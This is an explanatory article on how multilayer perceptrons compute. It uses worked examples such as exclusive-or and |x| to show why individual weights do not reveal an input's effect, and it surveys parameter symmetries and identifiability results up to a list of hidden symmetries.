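# Why a multilayer perceptron's weights do not show the function it computes, and why an input can matter for one case and not another

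## What does a multilayer perceptron compute, and what do its hidden layers do?

A multilayer perceptron is a neural network that passes its inputs through one or more hidden layers of simple computing units to produce an output. People use these networks for regression, classification and forecasting. Blocks of the same form are also parts of larger systems, including the transformers behind current language models. After training, a multilayer perceptron is a fixed list of numbers and a fixed rule for combining them. Anyone with the numbers and the rule can compute the output for any observation (one row of data, such as one patient or one image). But reading the numbers usually doesn't show which inputs the output depends on, or why the same input changes the prediction for one patient but not another. Both difficulties start in the hidden layers, so we begin with a model that has none.

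### A model without hidden layers

Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the inputs x₁ to xₙ, also called features, are the variables that describe an observation. Each input has one coefficient, which is the same for every observation. Suppose a regression predicts blood pressure and the coefficient on age is 0.5. Ten more years of age then add 5 points to the prediction, whether or not the person smokes and whatever they weigh. The coefficient shows exactly how the model uses age, even if its predictions are wrong.

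In a linear classifier, no input can change the effect of another. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. A linear classifier gives every pixel a fixed weight for each type of garment, whatever surrounds that pixel. But a bright pixel may be part of a sleeve, a collar or the strap of a handbag, and only the neighbouring pixels show which.

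The exclusive-or function is a much smaller example of the same failure. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For any linear function f(x₁, x₂) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, f(0,0) + f(1,1) equals f(0,1) + f(1,0), since both sums are 2b + w₁ + w₂. Exclusive-or needs the first sum to be 0 and the second to be 2, so no linear function can compute it. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), shows that least-squares regression on the four points sets both coefficients to 0 and the constant to ½, so the model predicts 0.5 everywhere. The output should rise with x₂ when x₁ is 0 and fall with x₂ when x₁ is 1, but a linear model has to use the same coefficient on x₂ in both cases, and the coefficient with the least squared error is 0.

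This little function has a place in the history of the field. The perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early model of a neuron, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and 0 otherwise. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, explain, one perceptron can compute "and" or "or", but Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that it cannot compute exclusive-or: no straight line separates the points (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). The remedy is to put a layer of units in between. (The name "multilayer perceptron" is strictly a misnomer, because the units in modern networks are not perceptrons. It stuck anyway.)

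### What a hidden layer adds

A multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer and one output computes

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where the sum runs over the hidden units. Each hidden unit j does three things. It multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results, which is what wⱼ·x stands for. It adds a constant bⱼ, its bias. Then it applies a fixed nonlinear function s, the activation function, to the total. The output is a second weighted sum, this time over the values of the hidden units, with weights vⱼ and a bias c. A weight, then, is a learned number that multiplies a value on its way from one unit to the next, and a bias is a learned constant that shifts a unit's sum.

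The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). An older choice, the sigmoid, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.37, and adding the bias gives 0.87. A sigmoid turns this into about 0.70, whereas a ReLU leaves it at 0.87. With a bias of −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the ReLU would output 0.

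The nonlinearity s makes the extra layer useful. Without s, the formula becomes c + Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), which multiplies out to a constant plus each input times its own coefficient. This is linear regression again, and adding more layers without a nonlinearity would not change that.

Deeper networks repeat the step, using the values of one hidden layer as inputs to the next. In the standard design, every unit receives a value from every unit in the previous layer, so each unit in the first hidden layer draws on all the inputs. Reed and Marks (1999), in *MLP Representational Capabilities*, say these layers are called "hidden" because nobody can observe them directly from the system's inputs and outputs. *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives a different reason that matters more here: the training data contain a target for the output but none for the hidden units.

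*Multilayer Perceptrons* reports that adding a hidden layer of 256 ReLU units raises accuracy on the clothing pictures from about 84% to about 87%. That is roughly a fifth fewer errors than the linear model makes. With ten types of garment, the hidden layer also increases the number of weights and biases to read from 7,850 to 203,530.

### Exclusive-or by hand

Two hidden units are enough for exclusive-or. *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives this solution:

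h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

In the general formula, this network's nine parameters are four input-to-hidden weights of 1, hidden biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

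Both hidden units depend on the sum of the inputs, so neither handles x₁ or x₂ alone. On these four observations, h₁ is the count of inputs equal to 1, and h₂ is the amount by which that count exceeds one. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the count goes from 0 to 1. When the count reaches 2, h₂ becomes 1, and its weight of −2 brings the output back to 0.

The observations (0,1) and (1,0) give identical hidden values, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as a merger of two input points into one. The merger lets the last layer succeed where linear regression failed, because three distinct points remain and a linear function of h₁ and h₂ fits them exactly.

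The last layer is still a linear model with readable coefficients, 1 on h₁ and −2 on h₂. But these coefficients apply to "how many" and "how many beyond one", not to x₁ or x₂, and the output layer receives no information about which input was 1. In this sense, a hidden layer puts an abstraction between input and output. The abstraction is easy to name in the toy network, but in a trained network with hundreds of hidden units, there may be no name for what a given unit computes.

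### Universal approximation

Exclusive-or is a single function on four points. A family of theorems from around 1990, usually called universal approximation theorems, describes what other functions a network with one hidden layer can approximate.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, assumed a continuous activation function s that approaches 1 for large positive values and 0 for large negative ones. Let f be any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive margin of error, however small. Then there is a finite number N of hidden units, with weights wⱼ and vⱼ and biases bⱼ, such that

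G(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, N

differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x of that range. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved a closely related result in the same year. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, then showed that the S-shape is unnecessary. Any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation function will do, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Hornik concluded that the power lies in the layered architecture rather than in a particular choice of s.

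Some condition on s is still necessary. If s is a polynomial of degree d, then every sum of such units is also a polynomial of degree at most d, no matter how many units are added.

ReLU is unbounded, so neither theorem covers it directly. But the difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0 for negative z, rises to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger z. Cybenko's theorem covers functions of this kind, so two ReLU units can replace one of Cybenko's. Leshno and colleagues (1993) proved a more general result for a broad family of activation functions that are not polynomials.

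These theorems do not establish how large a network must be. Cybenko wrote that the results concern only existence, and he suspected "quite strongly" that most approximation problems would need astronomical numbers of terms. *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains why this can happen in the worst case. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs, so picking out one of them takes 2ⁿ bits, and the network needs roughly that many adjustable numbers. More layers can help, since some functions that a deep network represents compactly would require exponentially many units in a single hidden layer. The theorems also do not guarantee that training will find suitable weights when they exist.

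Most importantly here, the theorems do not describe the weights. Cybenko's proof assumes that there is a continuous function that such sums cannot approximate, then derives a contradiction. This proves that suitable weights exist but does not show what they are.

Other proofs do construct weights. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of Michael Nielsen's online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, starts with a single input between 0 and 1. A sigmoid unit with a very large weight w, say 1,000, is almost a step function, with its step at −b/w, where b is the bias. A bias of −200 puts the step at 0.2, and a second unit with a bias of −400 has its step at 0.4. If the two units have output weights h and −h, their sum is a bump of height h between 0.2 and 0.4 and nearly zero elsewhere. Enough narrow bumps, side by side, can approximate any continuous curve.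 The network is then a lookup table, and someone who knew the scheme could read the function from the weights, because the biases give the position of each bump and the output weights give its height.

So legible weights are possible in principle, at least for a function of one input. Universal approximation is compatible with both legible weights and weights that nobody could interpret. Whether a real network's weights are legible depends on how they were set.

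### How training sets the weights

Training sets the weights of a real network. It starts from small random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets in the data. For exclusive-or, the loss could be the average squared error over the four points. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

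The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if one set is much easier to read. Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights, but small weights are not necessarily easy to read. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent would usually not find clean integer weights like those in the network above, even for exclusive-or. Swingler's *Opening the Black Box* notes that common training algorithms have no explicit means of arranging the features that hidden units detect, so several units may share one feature or overlap in what they respond to.

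### Two kinds of structure

Swingler also distinguishes the structure of a network from the structure of the function it computes. A network's structure is its units and the weights that connect them. The function's structure is which inputs matter, for which observations, and in what combination, though Swingler describes it by splitting the function into contributions from subsets of the inputs. The file that stores a trained network contains its units and weights, but the people who use the network mostly want to know about the structure of the function.

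The exclusive-or network shows how far apart the two can be. Keep both hidden units exactly as they are and change only the output weights:

| Weight on h₁ | Weight on h₂ | Function | When does changing x₂ change the output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2 | exclusive-or | always |
| 1 | −1 | or | only when x₁ is 0 |
| 0 | 1 | and | only when x₁ is 1 |

The effect of x₂ is quite different in the three functions. But x₁ and x₂ enter the network only through the first layer, and its four weights and two biases are the same in every row.

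## Why can a weight not be read as the effect of an input?

In a model without hidden layers, a weight is the effect of an input. Zivich and Naimi (2025) show this in *A primer on neural networks*, using survey data from 5,092 American adults to predict HDL cholesterol from age, gender, body weight and height. They used ordinary linear regression and a neural network with only input and output layers, and the two methods gave equivalent numbers, including a coefficient of −0.225 on body weight. In *Neural Networks as Linear Regression*, Loe, Murray and Wu (2026) explain to statisticians that a weight in such a network is a slope and a bias is an intercept.

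A hidden layer does not spoil this by itself, since without an activation function the layers collapse into a linear regression. As *Multilayer Perceptrons* shows, its weight matrix is W = W⁽¹⁾W⁽²⁾, the product of the two layers' matrices, and its bias is b⁽¹⁾W⁽²⁾ + b⁽²⁾. Take this small network:

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

Multiplying out gives 2x₁ + 7x₂. The coefficient on x₁ is 3·2 − 4·1 = 2, and the coefficient on x₂ is 3·1 − 4·(−1) = 7. So x₂ has a much larger effect, even though its first-layer weights are no larger in size than those of x₁. No single weight is the effect of an input here. But the products add up to true coefficients that hold for every observation, so a reader can calculate them once and ignore the hidden layer. This works at any depth. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) calls the product of all the layers the "end-to-end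 matrix".

### The effect of an input in a network with one hidden layer

Now put the activation function s back. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and zⱼ for that unit's weighted sum plus its bias:

zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · s(zⱼ)

Suppose xᵢ rises by a tiny amount δ while the other inputs stay the same. The sum zⱼ then changes by wᵢⱼδ. The value of the hidden unit changes by that amount times s′(zⱼ), the slope of the activation function at zⱼ. The output weight vⱼ multiplies this change again on the way to the output. Adding up the changes from all the hidden units and dividing by δ gives the effect of input i, which is the chain rule of calculus:

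∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ · s′(zⱼ) · wᵢⱼ

Two of the three factors are ordinary coefficients. The weight wᵢⱼ is the effect of xᵢ on the unit's sum, and vⱼ is the effect of the unit's value on the output. Zivich and Naimi suggest thinking of each unit as a small regression whose result feeds into other regressions. Within each small regression, the usual reading of a coefficient is correct.

The trouble comes from s′(zⱼ). Training fixes the weights, but zⱼ contains every input, so its slope depends on the whole observation. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when zⱼ is positive and 0 when it is negative. For a sigmoid, it is 0.25 when zⱼ is 0 and only about 0.007 when zⱼ is 5 or −5. If s did nothing at all, the slope would be 1 everywhere and the formula would reduce to Σⱼ vⱼwᵢⱼ, the coefficient from the collapsed matrix. (Some importance scores consist of such products of weights, with s′ left out.)

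*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) extends the formula to any number of layers as a chain of matrices. The software needs the weights, the activation functions and the values of the inputs to calculate the effect of an input.

In the exclusive-or network, the effect of x₂ can change with x₁ while the weights stay the same. The network's output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and it also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.3, the inputs add up to 0.5, so only the first unit is on and the effect of x₂ is 1. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3, they add up to 1.2, so both units are on and the effect of x₂ is 1 − 2 = −1.

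The formula describes only small changes, because a larger change can alter the slopes. If x₁ stays at 0.5 in the same network and x₂ rises from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0.5 to 1 and then falls back to 0.5. The total change is zero, although the effect of x₂ was 1 during the climb and −1 during the fall.

### Many paths from one input

A linear model has one coefficient for each input, but a network with one hidden layer has a weight from each input to every hidden unit. The formula adds up a contribution from every path through those units.

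McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, fitted both kinds of model to 1,338 records of American medical insurance charges. The linear regression has a coefficient of 0.339 on body mass index (BMI), so each extra point of BMI adds $339 to the predicted charges. A network with two hidden units predicted better, with a typical error of about $4,600 against $6,100. But it has two weights on BMI, 0.02 and 3.49. (McInerney and Burke rescaled the inputs for the network, so these sizes are not comparable with 0.339.)

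Neither weight is the effect of BMI. When McInerney and Burke plotted the network's average predictions, they found that a higher BMI increased the predicted charges only between a BMI of about 20 and 35. The two weights for the number of children, 0.12 and −0.22, have opposite signs, but the average effect of another child is positive and roughly constant. To work out this effect from the network, a reader also needs the output weights and the slopes.

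Paths can even cancel completely. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and this network:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂) − ReLU(10x₂)

Both sums are at least zero in this range, so each ReLU returns its sum unchanged. The two 10x₂ terms cancel, so the output is x₁. At (0.5, 0.3) the network computes 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, and at (0.5, 0.9) it computes 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. The input x₂ has by far the largest weights in the network but no effect on the output. With both units on, the formula also gives the effect of x₂ as 1·1·10 + (−1)·1·10 = 0.

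The cancellation holds only while both units are on. If x₁ could be −0.5, then at x₂ = 0.03 the first sum would be −0.2, the first unit would be off, and the output would be −0.3. At x₂ = 0 the output would be 0. So x₂ would affect the output, with no change to any weight.

This network is artificial, and ordinary training would rarely produce such a perfect cancellation, but training does not rule it out. Both 10s could be 3 or 300 without changing any output in the range, so the loss on the data does not favor small values, though a penalty on large weights would. McInerney and Burke guarded against partial cancellation in one of their simulations by giving all of an input's weights the same value, so that positive and negative weights could not offset each other.

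Another of their simulations examined whether the weights can at least be used to tell if an input matters at all. They generated data in which three of six inputs were irrelevant, fitted networks to 500 observations at a time, and tested whether all the weights leaving an input could be zero. The test should wrongly flag an irrelevant input about 5% of the time. It did so 5.5% of the time with two hidden units but 49% of the time with six, and increasing the sample to 2,000 observations only reduced the 49% to 30%. So when a network has more hidden units than relevant inputs, even weights that pass a significance test are poor evidence that an input has an effect.

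### The same weight with a different bias

In linear regression, the intercept shifts every prediction by the same amount and does not change the effects of the inputs. The bias of a hidden unit can change them because it is added before the activation function. It helps determine whether a ReLU unit is on, and the weights into the unit have no effect while it is off.

Consider three ReLU units that receive one input x between 0 and 10. Each has an incoming weight of 1.

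| Hidden unit | Bias | Effect of x on the unit's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 throughout |
| ReLU(x − 5) | −5 | 0 below 5, 1 above 5 |
| ReLU(x − 10) | −10 | 0 throughout |

The three incoming weights are identical, but the units behave differently. The first passes x on unchanged. The last outputs 0 for every x in the range, so it would contribute nothing even with an output weight of 1,000.

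Whether a unit switches on depends on the range of the data as well as the bias. If x ran from 0 to 20, the last unit would be on for half of the range. A unit that never switches on for one hospital's patients may switch on for another's, so a weight that has no effect at the first hospital can affect predictions at the second.

A network with a single input is easier to understand from the bends in its output curve than from its weights. A unit v·ReLU(wx + b) adds one bend at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by v times the size of w. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) describes one-input networks as a list of these breakpoints and changes of slope. Each item on the list combines two of a unit's parameters, so the list does not give w, b or v separately. With more inputs, the breakpoint becomes a flat boundary in the input space, which *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural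 Network Learning* (2025) calls a breakplane. The unit contributes nothing on one side of this boundary and a linear function on the other.

The calculation is short once it is clear which units are on. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) contains an example with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, in which the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. Each input's coefficient for each output is then the product of the two weights on the path between them through the first unit. The second unit's weights do not affect these coefficients, but they would for an observation that turned that unit on.

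### One hidden unit, several inputs

The output weights cannot be read as the effects of inputs either. Each is a true coefficient on the value of a hidden unit, but a hidden unit mixes its inputs, so its output weight does not belong to any one of them. In the exclusive-or network with inputs between 0 and 1, neither input alone can switch on the second hidden unit, so there is no sensible way to say how much of that unit's output weight of −2 is due to x₁.

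*Based on single-cell and transcriptome analysis of inflammatory pathway biomarkers* describes a network with three hidden units, trained to tell patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) from healthy people by the activity of four genes. The largest positive weight ran from a hidden unit called H1 to the output for COPD, and the researchers suggested that activation of H1 may help to distinguish the disease. That is a fair reading of H1, but in a standard network H1 combines all four genes, so its output weight does not show which of them matters. The researchers call the weight patterns preliminary and say that the biological interpretation needs more work.

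The second hidden unit of the insurance network is a clearer case. It has a weight of 3.49 on BMI and 14.54 on smoking, which is coded as 0 or 1. For a smoker and a non-smoker who are otherwise identical, the sums in this unit differ by 14.54, so at least one sum is more than 7 away from zero. If the unit is a sigmoid, the usual choice for such networks, its slope at that sum is below 0.001, against a maximum of 0.25. BMI can therefore have a noticeable effect through this unit for at most one of the two people, even though its weight is the same for both. McInerney and Burke's plots do show that the effect of each input depends on the other, since smoking adds much more to the predicted charges of people with a high BMI.

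This reading of the weights worked, but it needed two weights together, the shape of the activation function, and a comparison between two people. The network's tiny size also helped. In a larger network, as Swingler points out, overlapping units do not have independent roles. Some units also respond to several unrelated features. Pearce and Dooms (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, partly blame activation functions that act on each unit separately. These functions create interactions among many inputs at once, which makes a computation hard to trace through the layer.

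### What the weights do together

Epidemiologists ran into this problem in the 1990s. They were used to models in which each risk factor has its own coefficient, and critics faulted neural networks for failing to assess the relative importance of the inputs. Duh, Walker and Ayanian (1998) examined what the weights do instead. They took data from a case-control study, which compares people who have a condition with people who do not, and trained networks with zero, three and five hidden units on only two inputs, both strong determinants of case status. Every possible observation was then a point on a plane, so they could plot each network's output over the whole plane and see what level of risk it assigned to each region.

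The number of hidden units limits how the model can divide the map. With none, points with equal predicted risk lie on parallel straight lines, and the model can make only one straight cut. Each hidden unit adds its own cut. The ratio of the unit's two incoming weights sets the cut's direction, the bias helps set its position, and the output weight sets how much the prediction changes across it. Several cuts together form a region on the map, so no single weight corresponds to that region.

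Duh and colleagues found that three hidden units were too few to separate the cases fully from the controls. Five may have been optimal, though with a risk of overfitting, or fitting accidents of the data. The more complex networks were very good at marking out regions of uniform risk. Inside such a region, a small change in either input hardly changes the prediction, even though both inputs are strong determinants of the condition. Near the edge, the same change can matter a great deal. The network therefore has no single number for the effect of either input.

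This is one dataset with two inputs, and the method requires drawing the map, which nobody can do for ten inputs. Overfitting is also a serious concern for anyone who wants to interpret the regions. Landsittel, Gardner and Arena (1998), in *Identifying Populations at High Risk for Occupational Back Injury with Neutral Networks*, simulated workers with four risk factors that had nonlinear effects on injury. Networks with ten hidden units, and so 61 weights and biases, classified 85% of the workers in the training data correctly but only 67% of new ones. A plain logistic regression classified 74% and 71% correctly. The networks' weights must have partly fitted chance patterns in the training data.

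Duh and colleagues speculated that neural networks would be useful in epidemiology for recognising patterns, but would do badly on problems that involve "distinct effects of distinguishable predictors". This has held up well as a judgment on the weights, but it is too pessimistic about the networks themselves. The chain-rule formula gives a separate effect for each input, though each effect is specific to one observation.

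### Is there "no simple relationship"?

*Opening the black box of neural networks* (Zhang et al., 2018), a guide for clinical researchers, says there is "often no simple relationship" between a network's weights and the property it models. The property here is a real-world outcome, such as a patient's transfer to intensive care.

Zhang and colleagues' own demonstration supports the claim. They generated artificial patient data from a logistic regression model and then fitted a network with eight inputs and five hidden units. The relationship in the data was about as simple as such relationships get, with one coefficient for each input, but the network had 51 weights and biases, with five weights leaving each input. Zhang and colleagues are also right to say "often", because a person who builds a network by hand can make its weights legible, as in the lookup table made of bumps, and some arithmetic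 may be enough to work out what a very small trained network computes.

The weights and biases still determine the function completely, through the formula for f(x) above. The formula is exact, and the effects of the inputs follow from it, although it is long and no single term in it is the effect of an input. Zhang and colleagues contrast neural networks with regression, which they say has a "closed form function", and a reader could wrongly take this to mean that a network has no formula.

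Even someone who understood a network's function perfectly would not know whether changing an input would change a patient's outcome. The same is true of regression. Zhang and colleagues warn that their methods reveal associations, which may not be causal.

The cancelling network has the six weights 1, 10, 0, 10, 1 and −1. Putting all six into the formula shows, in two lines of algebra, that x₂ has no effect between 0 and 1, although someone who looked at the weights one at a time would conclude that x₂ dominates.

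## Can different weights compute the same function?

As the cancelling network showed, different weights can compute the same function, at least over a limited range of inputs. A striking fact about one set of weights may therefore have nothing to do with the function.

The architecture of a network, meaning the number of layers and of units in each, fixes how many weights and biases it has. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output (2-3-1 for short) has 13 parameters: 2·3 weights and 3 biases in its hidden layer, plus 3 weights and 1 bias in its output. If θ is the list of all the parameters and f_θ is the function the network computes with them, mathematicians call the map from θ to f_θ the realization map. Every θ gives exactly one function, but several θ may give the same one.

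### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

A symmetry is a change to the weights and biases that does not alter the function the network computes. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, and three of them matter for multilayer perceptrons.

Reordering the hidden units in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, whatever the activation function. For example, the output of the exclusive-or network is h₁ − 2h₂. Swapping the two hidden units, along with all their weights, changes the file but not the sum. A layer of n hidden units can be ordered in n! ways.

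Rescaling works for ReLU, because ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z) for any positive λ. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ therefore changes nothing:

v · ReLU(w·x + b) = (v/λ) · ReLU(λw·x + λb)

In the exclusive-or network, the two weights into h₁ and its output weight are all 1. Changing them to 100, 100 and 0.01 would leave the function unchanged. The size of a single weight in a ReLU network therefore means little. The ratio of two weights into the same unit means more, because rescaling can't change it.

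Sign flips work for tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights cancels out. (The sigmoid allows a similar flip if the output bias changes too, because it maps −z to 1 minus its value at z.)

Ten tanh units can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and each unit has two sign versions, which multiplies the count by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. As long as no unit is idle or a copy of another, this gives 3,715,891,200 different weight settings that compute exactly the same function. For the 256 ReLU units of the clothing classifier, the number of orders alone has 507 digits, and rescaling adds a continuous range of settings for every unit.

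For ReLU networks, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that every quasianalytic transformation that preserves the function for all settings of the weights is a combination of reordering and positive rescaling. Quasianalyticity is a strong smoothness condition under which a transformation's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. The theorem does not rule out other transformations that preserve the function only for particular weights.

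### Three networks for |x|

Here are three networks with one input and two hidden units each.

| Network | Formula | Output at −3 | Output at −0.5 | Output at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B | 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | 2·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

For inputs from −1 to 1, all three compute |x|, the size of x without its sign. This is obvious for A. In B, x + 1 is never negative in this range, so ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1 and the formula simplifies to 2·ReLU(x) − x. That is 2x − x = x for positive x, and −x for negative x. The same reasoning applies to C, which is the mirror image of B.

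No reordering or rescaling turns one of these networks into another. Positive rescaling keeps the sign of every weight, and the incoming weights are 1 and −1 in A, 1 and 1 in B, and −1 and −1 in C. The networks can still compute the same function over the input range because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. Reversing the sign of a ReLU unit's input therefore changes the output by a linear function, and a unit that is on over the whole range can compensate for that change. Other always-on units would also work. In B, for example, −ReLU(x + 5) + 5 could replace −ReLU(x + 1) + 1.

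The three networks differ outside the range. B outputs 1 for every input below −1, and C outputs 1 for every input above 1. Only A computes |x| for all numbers, and the only other networks with two hidden units that do so are reordered and rescaled copies of A. But if all the training data lie between −1 and 1, the three networks give the same outputs on all of it, no matter how much data there is. Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry "data-dependent" if it preserves the outputs only on some of the data.

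Some pairs of networks agree on every number and still differ by more than reordering and rescaling:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 1 = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 1)

Both sides describe a basin with a flat bottom of height 1 between −1 and 0, but the input to each unit has the opposite sign on the right. Reversing the signs leaves the linear functions x and −x − 1, which add up to a constant that the output bias absorbs. If the incoming weight of 1 in the first unit on the left were 1.01, the x terms would no longer cancel, and no network with both signs reversed would compute the same function.

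### When the function determines the weights

A network's parameters are identifiable if the function it computes determines them up to the simple symmetries, which for ReLU are reordering and rescaling the hidden units. Identifiable parameters are common. If they were rare, there would be little point in asking what a particular hidden unit does, since another network with the same function might have no such unit.

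The oldest results are for tanh networks. Héctor Sussmann (1992) studied networks with one hidden layer that are minimal, meaning that no smaller network computes the same function. He showed that if two minimal tanh networks compute the same function, they have the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. This is because tanh units add up to a constant only if some of them are constant or are copies or mirror images of each other. Subtracting one network from the other leaves a sum of tanh units that equals a constant, so each unit in one network must match a unit in the other, up to sign. ReLU units lack this property. In the basin example, moving everything to one side leaves four different ReLU units that add up to a constant. Charles Fefferman (1994) extended the tanh result to deep networks. According to the summary in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural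 network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023), the function determines even the number of layers and units under a few generic conditions.

A condition is generic if almost every choice of weights meets it and only special coincidences break it, such as the exact cancellation in the basin. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) credit Petzka and colleagues (2020) with showing that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a generic choice of weights has only the simple symmetries. The result assumes that the function is known for all inputs, unlike in the |x| example.

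The exclusive-or network can illustrate how to recover weights. Suppose someone can query it with any two numbers but can't see its weights. They know only that it has two hidden ReLU units.

1. The output is 0 wherever x₁ + x₂ is negative. When the sum passes 0, the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ both jump from 0 to 1. When it passes 1, both fall from 1 to −1.
2. Each jump marks the boundary of one hidden unit, the line where its weighted sum is zero. So one unit has its boundary at x₁ + x₂ = 0 and the other at x₁ + x₂ = 1.
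3. The size of a jump is the unit's output weight times its incoming weights. The products are (1, 1) for one unit and (−2, −2) for the other.
4. A unit that faced the other way would leave a linear function behind. Neither product is zero and they don't cancel, so nothing could compensate for it. This settles which side of its boundary each unit is on.

The only remaining choice is how to split each product between the incoming and outgoing weights, which is the rescaling symmetry. Weights of (1, 1) with an output weight of 1 are as good as any other split.

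*Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) gives an algorithm that approximately recovers a network's weights from queries. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, called its boundary. The boundary of a second-layer unit bends where it crosses one of these lines, because the unit's weighted sum changes slope there. The straight lines therefore belong to the first layer, and the angle of each bend depends on the weight between the two units. The algorithm works through the layers in this way. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, it requires each unit's boundary to cross those of all units in the neighbouring layers. The network must also compute a different linear function on each side of every boundary, since otherwise its outputs would not reveal the boundary.

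Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out two limits of this result. It compares a network only with others that meet the same conditions, so it doesn't rule out a very different network that computes the same function. It also leaves open which way the units of the last hidden layer face, and the basin is an example of this.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues note that recovering a network's weights from its function makes the network easier to attack and could expose sensitive training data, but also gives people who interpret hidden layers a firmer basis for their work. They give conditions under which the function on part of the input space determines all the weights, and hence the function everywhere else. The networks for |x| can't meet these conditions on the range from −1 to 1.

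All these theorems apply only to networks that compute exactly the same function. Two networks whose outputs are close can have very different weights. For example, three ReLU units can make a bump that is only 0.01 high but has sides with a slope of 1,000. That slope takes large weights, yet the output stays within 0.01 of the output of a network with all weights at zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that this can happen at any depth and for any activation function in practical use, as long as the first hidden layer has at least three units. Two training runs almost never end in exactly the same function, so identifiability does not guarantee that their weights will be similar.

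### Hidden symmetries in deep networks

In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call a symmetry of a particular setting of the weights "hidden" if it goes beyond reordering and rescaling. They describe four ways hidden symmetries can arise.

- **A unit that never switches on.** The values that leave a ReLU layer are never negative. If a unit in the next layer has only negative weights and a negative bias, it is always off, and small changes to its weights do nothing.
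- **Two connected units that are never on together.** Take h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), followed by g = ReLU(h₂ − w·h₁) in the next layer. For positive x, h₂ is 0 and g is off. For negative x, h₁ is 0 and w multiplies nothing. So g equals ReLU(−x) for every positive w, whether 1 or 500.
- **A later layer that wipes out earlier detail.** If a ReLU is off over a whole area, anything that earlier layers computed there may be lost, together with the effect of the weights that computed it.
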